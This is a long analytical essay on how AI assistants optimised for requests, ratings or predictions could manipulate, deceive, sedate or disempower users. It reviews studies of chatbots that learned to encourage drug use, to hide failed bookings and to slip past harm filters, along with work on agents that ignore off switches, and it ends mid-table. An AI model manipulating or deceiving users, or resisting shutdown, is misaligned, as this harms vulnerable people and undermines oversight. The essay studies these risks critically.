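An assistant scored on the share of requests it meets will score higher if Ruth is sedated. If the designers treat a day without requests as perfect, it will score just as high if she is dead. An assistant that only loses points for refusals also gains by sedating her, and it would lose no further points if she died.

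Subtracting refusals from requests met protects Ruth in this example because the assistant can meet most of her requests. If it could meet only seven of the twelve, it would score 2 with Ruth alert and 3 with her sedated. This rule therefore protects people least when they want things that are hard to provide.

Agents that obey instructions raise a similar difficulty, because an incapacitated person doesn't give any. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if it shuts down whenever the person asks it to. The assistant that sedates Ruth can satisfy this definition, since it would stop if she asked, but she never does. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the agent to ensure that the person is "vigilant", meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever the information she has implies that she would be worse off if the agent continued than if it stopped. A heavily sedated person would not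 reliably do this.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that is obedient and cautious, and ensures the person's vigilance, will leave her no worse off on average than the neutral level. Because the guarantee concerns the overall result, the agent can still do some harm if it does enough good elsewhere. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power, and she could be vigilant and still leave it running. The definition of vigilance also doesn't cover what she can do apart from asking for a shutdown, so a person might count as vigilant while depending on the agent for many other things.

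### An agent that does not need the person

Some targets give an agent no reason either to incapacitate people or to keep them well. Suppose the assistant serves Ruth's counterfactual choice, meaning what she would have chosen without the assistant. Nothing that happens to the actual Ruth can change that choice, so the assistant cannot gain by altering what she wants. But if the target includes only her choice to take a taxi every Tuesday, the assistant succeeds by sending one, even if Ruth is too confused to get in. Using a list of choices she recorded last year as the target would have the same effect.

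Such an agent will not necessarily harm Ruth, but a trivial advantage could lead it to. The assistant might save time by keeping her drowsy, or money by choosing a cheaper medicine that leaves her muddled, and its score includes no penalty for either. Designers would have to add her health to the goal separately.

The assistant is indifferent because its target covers so little. If the designers ask which whole course of events the counterfactual Ruth would have chosen, the assistant has a strong reason to protect the actual Ruth, because the counterfactual Ruth will care a great deal about whether she stays conscious and able to get about. If they ask only about taxis and meals, her health matters to the assistant only when a taxi or a meal depends on it.

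Attempts to make agents accept shutdown have produced a similar indifference. Carey and Everitt review a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent when someone tells it to shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the instruction. The agent then has no reason to influence what people tell it, but also no reason to make sure they give the right instruction. A later version gives the agent a reason to prepare for every instruction, but still no reason to keep people properly informed.

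Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking to it. The chatbot can manipulate her and then do the opposite of what she tells it, so that it shuts down whenever she would be better off without it. The result is right, but her instructions give her no real control over the chatbot. An agent that could do this would have little use for her judgement, and so little reason to preserve it.

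### Would a good predictor refrain?

Hardly anyone would freely choose to lose their faculties, and an agent that is good at predicting free choices should know this. This is one of the easiest facts to learn about people, since it is clear from laws, medical ethics and ordinary conversation. This objection defeats the crudest version of the argument, in which a very capable agent sedates people because it hasn't learned that they don't want to be sedated.

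It also succeeds more generally if the designers set the target well. The target must include what people would choose for their own minds and bodies, and it must depend on what they would choose before the agent affects them. The agent must also give those choices enough weight that no convenience or gain in efficiency can outweigh them. The assistant then cannot justify sedating Ruth on the grounds that her requests would be simpler or that she might otherwise cancel the physiotherapist.

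People sometimes choose to be incapacitated, as when they accept an anaesthetic before surgery. Ruth agreed to a sedative at night, so the assistant cannot follow a rule against all sedation and has to learn the limits of her consent. Her prescription left some of this to the assistant's judgement.

An agent may also predict people's choices well and still have an incomplete model of what those choices are worth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which uses the original name for assistance games, shows the harm a single programming error can do. An agent chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. In one case out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the agent believes the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever the person tells it. The person therefore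 loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. No one can gain more than 2 in the game, so the person can expect a loss overall whatever she does.

An off switch does not help if the agent is free to ignore it. Carey finds that a switch the agent must obey raises the expected result to 0.9, provided the agent cannot avoid the situations in which people can use it. Watching the person for longer does not correct the agent, because its model does not allow for the programmer's mistake. The error in Carey's game is deliberately simple, and the game does not measure how often designers would make a comparable one.

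Ruth's assistant could have a less obvious fault of this kind. If its model assigned value to calm and freedom from pain but none to alertness, it would count her sedation as a success. It might correctly predict that she would refuse the second dose if asked, but give it anyway because it treated her refusal as a mistake, as it might treat her refusal of the walking frame.

The objection also fails if the target records only some choices. If the assistant asks Ruth which soup she wants but not whether she wants the afternoon dose, her views on the dose do not affect its score. If the target is her later choice, the assistant might wait to ask until she is too drowsy to answer, or until its own actions have changed her answer, as in the heroin model.

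Dependence is a harder case because people often agree to it in stages. Ruth would probably be glad to let the assistant sort her tablets, and later to let it pay her bills and answer the telephone. She might have refused the whole arrangement if someone had described it to her in March. An assistant that checks each step against what she would choose at the time will find nothing wrong, even if it predicts her choices perfectly. The objection is therefore much stronger against sedation or death than against a gradual loss of the ability to manage alone.

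An agent can also incapacitate someone without having any reason to, because it may know what she wants but not how its actions will affect her. If a new tablet slows Ruth's thinking a little each month, the assistant may know that she would never accept this and still reorder the tablet, because it has not connected the tablet with the change.

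## What trained and deployed systems have shown

Researchers have tested parts of these arguments on language models and recommender systems, whose designers train them to earn good ratings or hold people's attention. These systems learn human values only partly, if at all, but their training rewards something close to what people later choose.

### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot trained to earn good ratings from its users would learn to manipulate them. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Before the experiment, the model behaved well in almost all the tests, apart from some of the advice conversations. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, who gave a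 thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely, and the updated chatbot was used in the next round.

Other language models played the users. The conversations began from 128,000 different situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for doing it | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
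| Booking: a user asks for a flight, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the chatbot stopped mentioning the bad consequences of what users wanted to do, and sometimes told them how to do it.

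These settings test different parts of the theory. The therapy users already want the drug and rate a single reply, so the chatbot can get high ratings by agreeing with them, without changing what they want. The booking setting resembles Ruth's failed prescription renewals, because the user cannot see the error and bases her rating on what the chatbot tells her. The advice setting comes closest to testing the argument about changing people. The chatbot influences an undecided user, who then enjoys the harmful act and gives the chatbot's later messages higher ratings. However, Williams and colleagues wrote this enjoyment into the simulation, and they acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

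### Two users in a hundred

Many people would not welcome a therapy chatbot's recommendation to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent.

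Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues then gave the trained chatbot two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the gullible user and gave the independent user appropriate advice.

A small minority is enough because the chatbot can tell the groups apart and encourage drug use only in the users who respond well to it. If it had to treat everyone alike, doing so would please two users in a hundred and annoy the rest, so training would discourage it. The result held even when Williams and colleagues removed any mention of gullibility from the descriptions. Any detail that separated the groups would probably be enough, although real conversations may contain much less reliable clues than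 simulated ones.

Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot trained with a mix of users, 10% of them gameable, to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading her situation, and it was often willing to deceive her for her supposed benefit. The training did not use written reasoning, so it never directly rewarded these justifications. The justifications are still weak evidence of intent, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

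### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. It did score better on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), but these tests were poor at detecting the problem. A chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gameable scored about the same as the original model, presumably because nothing in the tests would identify a user as gameable.

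The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this filter. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

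In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned from the borderline conversations that were left and went on to behave in clearly harmful ways. Byrnes fears this kind of failure, in which a system with something to gain finds the gaps in an inexact rule. Training strengthened whichever replies passed the filter and pleased the user, so the chatbot did not have to look for the gaps deliberately.

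The same problems appeared in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original. Williams and colleagues also tried training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. In theory, harm would be expected to increase, because a system that plans further ahead can gain more by influencing people. Williams and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training, so it is at most weak evidence against the prediction.

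None of the users in these experiments was a real person. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used human raters, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can lead language models to mislead raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This finding supports the booking result more than the therapy result, because the raters misjudged answers but did not acquire new wants.

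### Recommenders that moved simulated tastes

Earlier experiments on recommenders looked more directly at whether a system changes what people want. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, described each simulated user's tastes by a list of numbers, *u*, and each item by another list, *x*. The value of an item to the user is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

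value = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_dx_d

At each step, the recommender shows the user several items, and she chooses one. Her tastes then shift in response to what she has seen. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, either because more items suit them or because people with strong tastes engage more.

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over many steps pushed the whole group of users towards the same tastes. A recommender that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. When users saw random recommendations, their tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

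Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from a chosen baseline, such as how those tastes would have changed under random recommendations. On their measure for flagging unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one.

The long-term recommender shifted people's tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy, as the argument from easy wants predicts. The short-term recommender shifted tastes in the same direction without planning to, so limiting how far ahead a system plans would have reduced the shift but not prevented it. Both results depend on the rule for how tastes respond to recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues took from earlier work. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

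### The flattering GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, later gave a rough idea of what ratings can do outside a simulation. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

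OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the effect, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Ratings also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

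The episode supports the claim that training on approval can make a system more agreeable in ways that are bad for the user. It does not show how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI had altered several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report how the model would have behaved without the new reward. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o was trying to make people easier to please in the future. A system that had learned only which replies people liked would have behaved in much the same way.

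In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage advice that people come to regret. But someone may be satisfied in the long term because the system has changed what she wants, as Ruth was in September, and asking her later would not reveal this.

### A week of conversations with Claude

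Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such effects in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

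They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did afterwards, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort someone's beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion, and severe potential to distort her actions if she lets it make many of her decisions.

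| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
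| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

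The chatbot most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the chatbot treated ordinary events as proof. Others said they were prophets or gods, and it told them they were right. It seldom made things up. Users generally asked for confirmation and then built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew over time. This is closer to the therapy experiment, in which the chatbot encouraged wishes that people already had, than to the case of Bob, whom the recommender changed against his initial wishes.

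Other users had the chatbot write messages to partners or relatives and sent the messages unchanged. Some regretted this and told the chatbot things like "it wasn't me". To make this complaint, a person must still have some sense of what she would have said herself.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

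When there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more approval than average, but those who seemed to have accepted someone else's value judgements or acted against their own values gave much less. The classifiers often recognised these last two cases from expressions of regret. Ratings can therefore discourage harms that people notice before they rate, but may reward those they don't notice. If Ruth believes the false story about the broken lift, she may thank the assistant for warning her.

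This comparison does not prove that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different replies. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

Such preferences may not end up in a trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way hardly changed how often they were disempowering. The reward model did not strongly encourage such replies, as raw ratings might have, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

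In the rated interactions, the potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new versions of Claude, but it was gradual and also appeared within individual topics. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

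All these figures depend on the classifiers. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so the two could still often disagree about whether a case was moderate or severe. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it, and it could not track how a person's wants changed over several months.

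### Evidence about mental health

There is good evidence that people in acute distress talk to chatbots and that chatbots sometimes confirm delusional beliefs, but how often chatbots make anyone ill is much less clear.

Sharma and colleagues found that potential disempowerment was more common among users who were more vulnerable or relied more heavily on the chatbot. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common as vulnerability, reliance and emotional attachment increased. These correlations don't establish cause. A conversation may make a distressed person worse, distress may lead a person to seek the kind of conversation that the classifiers flag, or both could happen to the same person.

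In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted beliefs about conspiracies, surveillance or the hidden feelings of people they were attracted to. Some ended relationships or confronted people, and the consequences included financial losses, isolation and damage to their health. Most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports that link long conversations with chatbots to delusions and later harm. Such cases show that a chatbot can be involved in a person's decline, but they usually don't show whether the person would have declined without it.

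Families have also sued chatbot companies, alleging that their products contributed to suicides. Lawsuits can reveal private conversations and company records, but a complaint presents one side's account, and a settlement may leave the cause undecided. Researchers also can't use lawsuits to estimate how common such harm is, because the cases begin with people who have already been harmed.

A study of whether a chatbot affects its users' health would compare similar people who use different versions of it, or none, and follow their health. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had part of this design, since some users received the new version and others did not. But OpenAI says such trials record ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. It acknowledged that the model's behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not report measuring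 either.

### How well language models persuade

An agent can gain by changing people's wants only if it is able to change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the change in agreement, in points, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

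| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

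The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

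These claims were about equally associated with persuasion whether they were accurate or not, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This kind of influence is hard to classify because the AI gave reasons and evidence, as a rational persuader does, but faster than most people could check them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

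Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A single conversation would therefore do little to help an agent permanently change someone's preferences. An assistant that talks to a person every day has many more chances to persuade them, but these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a lasting effect.

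### Manipulation without instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a hidden goal, such as getting someone to support a policy. In some conversations, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In others, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it was told to use manipulative tactics, and 8.8% did when it was not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues in both cases.

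The 8.8% figure suggests that a model may use some manipulative tactics simply because it has a goal they might serve. The experiment did not measure a rate for conversations without a hidden goal, because the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to the model. Another language model counted the cues, so the figure depends on how well that model recognised them.

Among the cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with a lower chance that people would change their minds or act as the model wanted, while attacks on outsiders were associated with a higher chance that people would change their minds. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective when people were choosing investments and least effective when they were choosing health supplements.

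In both sets of persuasion experiments, the researchers gave the models the goal of influencing people. The results therefore show what models can do when given that goal, but not whether a model trained to satisfy people would adopt influence as a strategy of its own. Williams and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that question because their chatbot learned its tactics from the reward. But the reward depended on simulated users, and in the therapy experiment the chatbot could get it without changing those users.

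### The search for incapacitation

None of these studies reports a system that incapacitated a person to satisfy or predict their choices. This is weak evidence that a system would not do so, because the systems studied could only write text, use simple tools or choose what to show people, and none of the studies was designed to test for incapacitation. The studies also did not score language models on how well they predicted people, so they provide no evidence about whether a model scored this way would learn to make people more predictable.

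In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot encouraged drug use that could incapacitate a real person. But in the therapy setting, the chatbot earned its rating by supporting the user's wish, and it would have earned the same rating if the drug had no effect. The experiment did not include the later stage at which an impaired user makes fewer requests or stops objecting.

The conversations with Claude contain signs of dependence, a milder form of incapacitation. Some users said they could not make a decision alone, and one summary gives "should I shower or eat first" as a typical question. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether these users had been more capable before they began using the chatbot. According to the same summary, some users avoided other kinds of help that the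 chatbot had recommended. A chatbot trying to keep them dependent would have discouraged them from seeking that help.

A direct test could use a simulated patient and an assistant that controls her medicines. Researchers would reward one group of assistants for the share of her requests they met, and another for her wellbeing, measured partly by her alertness. If only the first group learned to sedate her, the reward would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to vary how the drugs affected her requests, since otherwise the result might depend on a rule they had written into the simulation.

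## Security, wellbeing and agency as separate requirements

An experiment that rewarded assistants for a patient's wellbeing would have to specify what wellbeing includes. If it counted only her comfort, it might also reward sedation. Ruth's family want at least three things for her. The first is *security*, which means that nothing harms or interferes with her body, mind or surroundings. The second is *wellbeing*, which includes her health and means that her life goes well for her. The third is *agency*, her continuing ability to form her own aims and act on them.

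Security, wellbeing and agency do not guarantee one another. If an AI assistant locks a woman in her home, she is safe from traffic and icy pavements, but she may be miserable and can carry out few of her plans. A drug might keep her cheerful while she forgets those plans and fails to notice a smell of gas. If everyone leaves her alone, she can do whatever she likes, but she may hurt herself, for example by falling off a ladder.

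A locked door protects the person behind it only from outside dangers, because the lock itself interferes with her. Designers who measured security by counting injuries would miss this interference.

An assistant that used a single score for agency and wellbeing could offset a person's loss of control with a gain in comfort. This is a practical reason to keep the two separate, even if agency is part of wellbeing, as some writers would argue. On the "capabilities" view of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, for example, a good life requires real opportunities as well as achievements.

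| | Security | Wellbeing | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Someone has interfered with her judgement, and she may misjudge dangers | She may lose friends, money or health, even if she says she is content | She can still act, but on aims that someone else has shaped |
| Incapacitation | She cannot notice danger, escape it or call for help | Her health and friendships suffer, even if she feels no distress | She cannot form aims, or cannot carry them out |

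An agent can damage a person's security, wellbeing or agency while improving another of the three. An assistant that frightens Ruth into staying indoors may prevent a fall, and its designers will record this as a success if they count only falls.

### Making one of them the goal

Suppose Ruth has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious fall each time she walks to the shops and a 1 in 10,000 chance during an afternoon at home. An assistant whose only goal is to prevent injuries will keep her in, because nothing in that goal counts in favour of going out. Even if the pavements become safer, it will keep her in until walking is at least as safe as staying at home. If it plans far enough ahead to predict that inactivity will weaken her, it may have her exercise, but indoors on a treadmill with rails.

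*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) shows a milder form of this conflict in a small experiment where eight people played Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. On their own, they landed at the site only 14% of the time. An automatic copilot brought crashes down to 3.6% but also reduced the players' autonomy. A second system, IDA, which intervenes more selectively, also crashed significantly less often than unaided players, and people rated it better than the copilot for control and autonomy. Better assistance can therefore sometimes provide more of both security and agency, so the two do not always trade off at a fixed rate.

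Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have a machine maximise signs of happiness shows the danger of pursuing wellbeing alone. A better recogniser of happiness would reject the mechanical dolls that Soares described, but even a perfect one would accept people who had been given drugs or brain stimulation, because they would really feel happy. The machine could therefore meet its goal by altering people instead of improving their circumstances.

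Designers could measure more than feelings. Including health would rule out most drugs, and including friendship would rule out leaving a contented Ruth alone all day. But suppose a harmless treatment could stop her from missing her friend. If the designers measure her wellbeing by how she feels, or by how many of her wants go unmet, the treatment works as well as a visit and costs less than a year of taxi rides. Robert Nozick made a related point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had.

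Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different design, in which the machine learns human values statistically and judges what happens at one time from the viewpoint of people at another time. A plan to drug people would then have to satisfy people it had not yet drugged. He calls this design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it does not match his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts it because he expects a libertarian approach to create competition among AI systems, which might endanger humans.

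If agency is the assistant's only goal, the results depend on whether designers tell it to respect agency or to maximise it. An assistant that only respects Ruth's agency will do nothing when she stops taking her heart medicine. An assistant that maximises her agency over the next ten years may force her to take it, because a stroke could leave her unable to speak or walk. To her, this would feel much like an assistant that cared only about security.

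### Overruling people for their own good

Overruling someone's choice for her own good is called paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person usually cares more about her own wellbeing than anyone else does and knows more about her own circumstances, so outsiders will often be wrong to interfere. But if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought someone may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If he only risks falling, Mill would warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect.

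The case for going further is that people often fail to do what they want, and some mistakes are permanent. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) compares some interference to an insurance policy that people might take out against their own dangerous and irreversible decisions. Ruth did something similar in March when she asked the assistant to keep nagging her about her exercises.

Some of Mill's reasons are weaker when applied to an AI assistant. It may know that two of Ruth's tablets interact badly even if she doesn't, and it may have seen thousands of similar cases. But there are also new reasons for caution. People often justify paternalism by saying that the person will be grateful later, which is poor evidence when the assistant can influence what she is grateful for. And if the same assistant works in a million homes, a slight error in its view of when to step in will be repeated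 in all of them.

The case for interfering is therefore strongest when a person has missed a fact, the harm would be severe, and the interference is brief. If Ruth forgets a lit gas ring, the assistant should turn it off. If she wants to stop taking her heart tablets because they make her dizzy, and she understands the risk, the assistant should argue with her and offer to ring her doctor, but it should not crush the tablets into her soup. The right choice is less clear when her understanding comes and goes, because requiring the assistant to wait until she is lucid also lets it decide when she is lucid.

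### Agency as a sum of goals

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems that do what people intend, or what people would judge acceptable, need a separate objective for human agency. They expect such systems to simplify people's aims, because simple aims are easier to satisfy.

They add that people may not notice a loss of agency. According to one neuroscience theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens, and a match produces a feeling of control. The comparison does not check where the aim came from. If the assistant persuades Ruth to stay in and she does, she will feel in control. Asking people whether they feel free is therefore a weak test of their agency.

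Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency at time *t* as the total value of the goals open to her:

F_t = Σ f(g_i,t)

Here g_i,t is one of her goals, and *f* measures how much it contributes to her long-term wellbeing, taking into account how able she is to achieve it. A plain sum has an obvious fault, since a large gain in one goal can hide the complete loss of another. To prevent this, they score an action by a weighted sum of what the goals are worth afterwards:

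K′ = Σ U_i × f(g_i,t+1)

The weight U_i is 1 if the goal has kept or increased its value. Otherwise it is ζ_i, a penalty that the designers choose.

Written this way, the penalty fails when a plan removes a goal completely, which is the case it was meant for. Suppose Ruth has three goals, walking to the shops, seeing her friend and cooking, each worth 4, for a total of 12. One plan ends the walks and raises the other two goals to 7 each. The plain sum rises to 14, and so does the weighted sum, because the penalty weight is multiplied by 0. If the weight is −5, a second plan that leaves the walks worth 1 and also raises the other goals to 7 scores 7 + 7 − 5 = 9, so the assistant would prefer ending her walks to making them worse. Designers could avoid this by applying the penalty to the amount lost instead of the amount left.

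A deeper difficulty is that Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote wellbeing. An assistant therefore can't claim to increase Ruth's agency by offering her cigarettes. But if she wants to smoke and the assistant stops her, she loses no agency by this definition. Somebody has to decide which goals count. Mitelut and colleagues expect people to miss many effects on agency, so they want AI systems increasingly to evaluate those effects. People would then depend on an AI system's judgement to protect their control over their own lives. As a start, Mitelut and colleagues suggest that AI systems check their actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which at least gives people a public list to debate.

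### Four options and a small push

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. In the first simulation, the options give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 on average. The person picks at random while an AI system learns the options' values by watching. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the system rated the third option best 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%. Its estimates shift with recent outcomes, so it can favor some options even though all four are equally good on average.

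In the next simulation, the value of each of the four options to the person drifts at random, and she keeps using all of them. Mitelut and colleagues then add a system that recommends the option it estimates she values most and slightly raises that option's value to her. Each increase is only 1/200 as large as the random influence, but after 10,000 steps she chooses that option almost every time.

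Such a small push can matter because it keeps going in the same direction. If each random change has a typical size of 1, then 10,000 of them mostly cancel out and leave a net change of around 100, while 10,000 pushes of 0.005 towards the same option add up to 50. A system that knew only the person's starting values also narrowed her choices, but by less. When the system had a hard limit on how far it could lower the value of an option, the person kept using all four options, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

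Mitelut and colleagues programmed the push on people into these simulations. The system does not choose to push and is not rewarded for it, so the simulations do not show that a system will learn to do so. Their claim that AI systems must converge on reducing agency is therefore much stronger than their evidence. For the claim to hold, all the conditions that make changing people's wants worthwhile would also have to be met.

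It is also unclear that the simulated person has lost agency. All four options are still available, but she has stopped choosing three of them. Her total reward is higher than it was without the system. Someone who had discovered a love of the cello might produce the same figures. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how she came to prefer the fourth option, but the simulation records only that she does.

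Commenting on an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a reader objected that people typically value having good options to choose from, so an AI that learned human values would learn this one too. One of the researchers replied that agency needs priority, and probably a place outside the ordinary objective, because a system that optimises hard will otherwise trade it away. He added that human values are flexible and have no biological limit that would prevent this. The objection is fair for a system that has learned everything people value, but the reply is more persuasive for real systems, because their objectives leave things out.

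### Counting a person's options in bits

Empowerment is a more precise measure, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here *s* is her present situation, *A* is what she does over some period, and S′ is the situation at the end of it. The mutual information, *I*, is the number of bits an observer would gain about S′ by learning *A*. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. When each action reliably leads to one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach.

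| Ruth's situation | Outcomes she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
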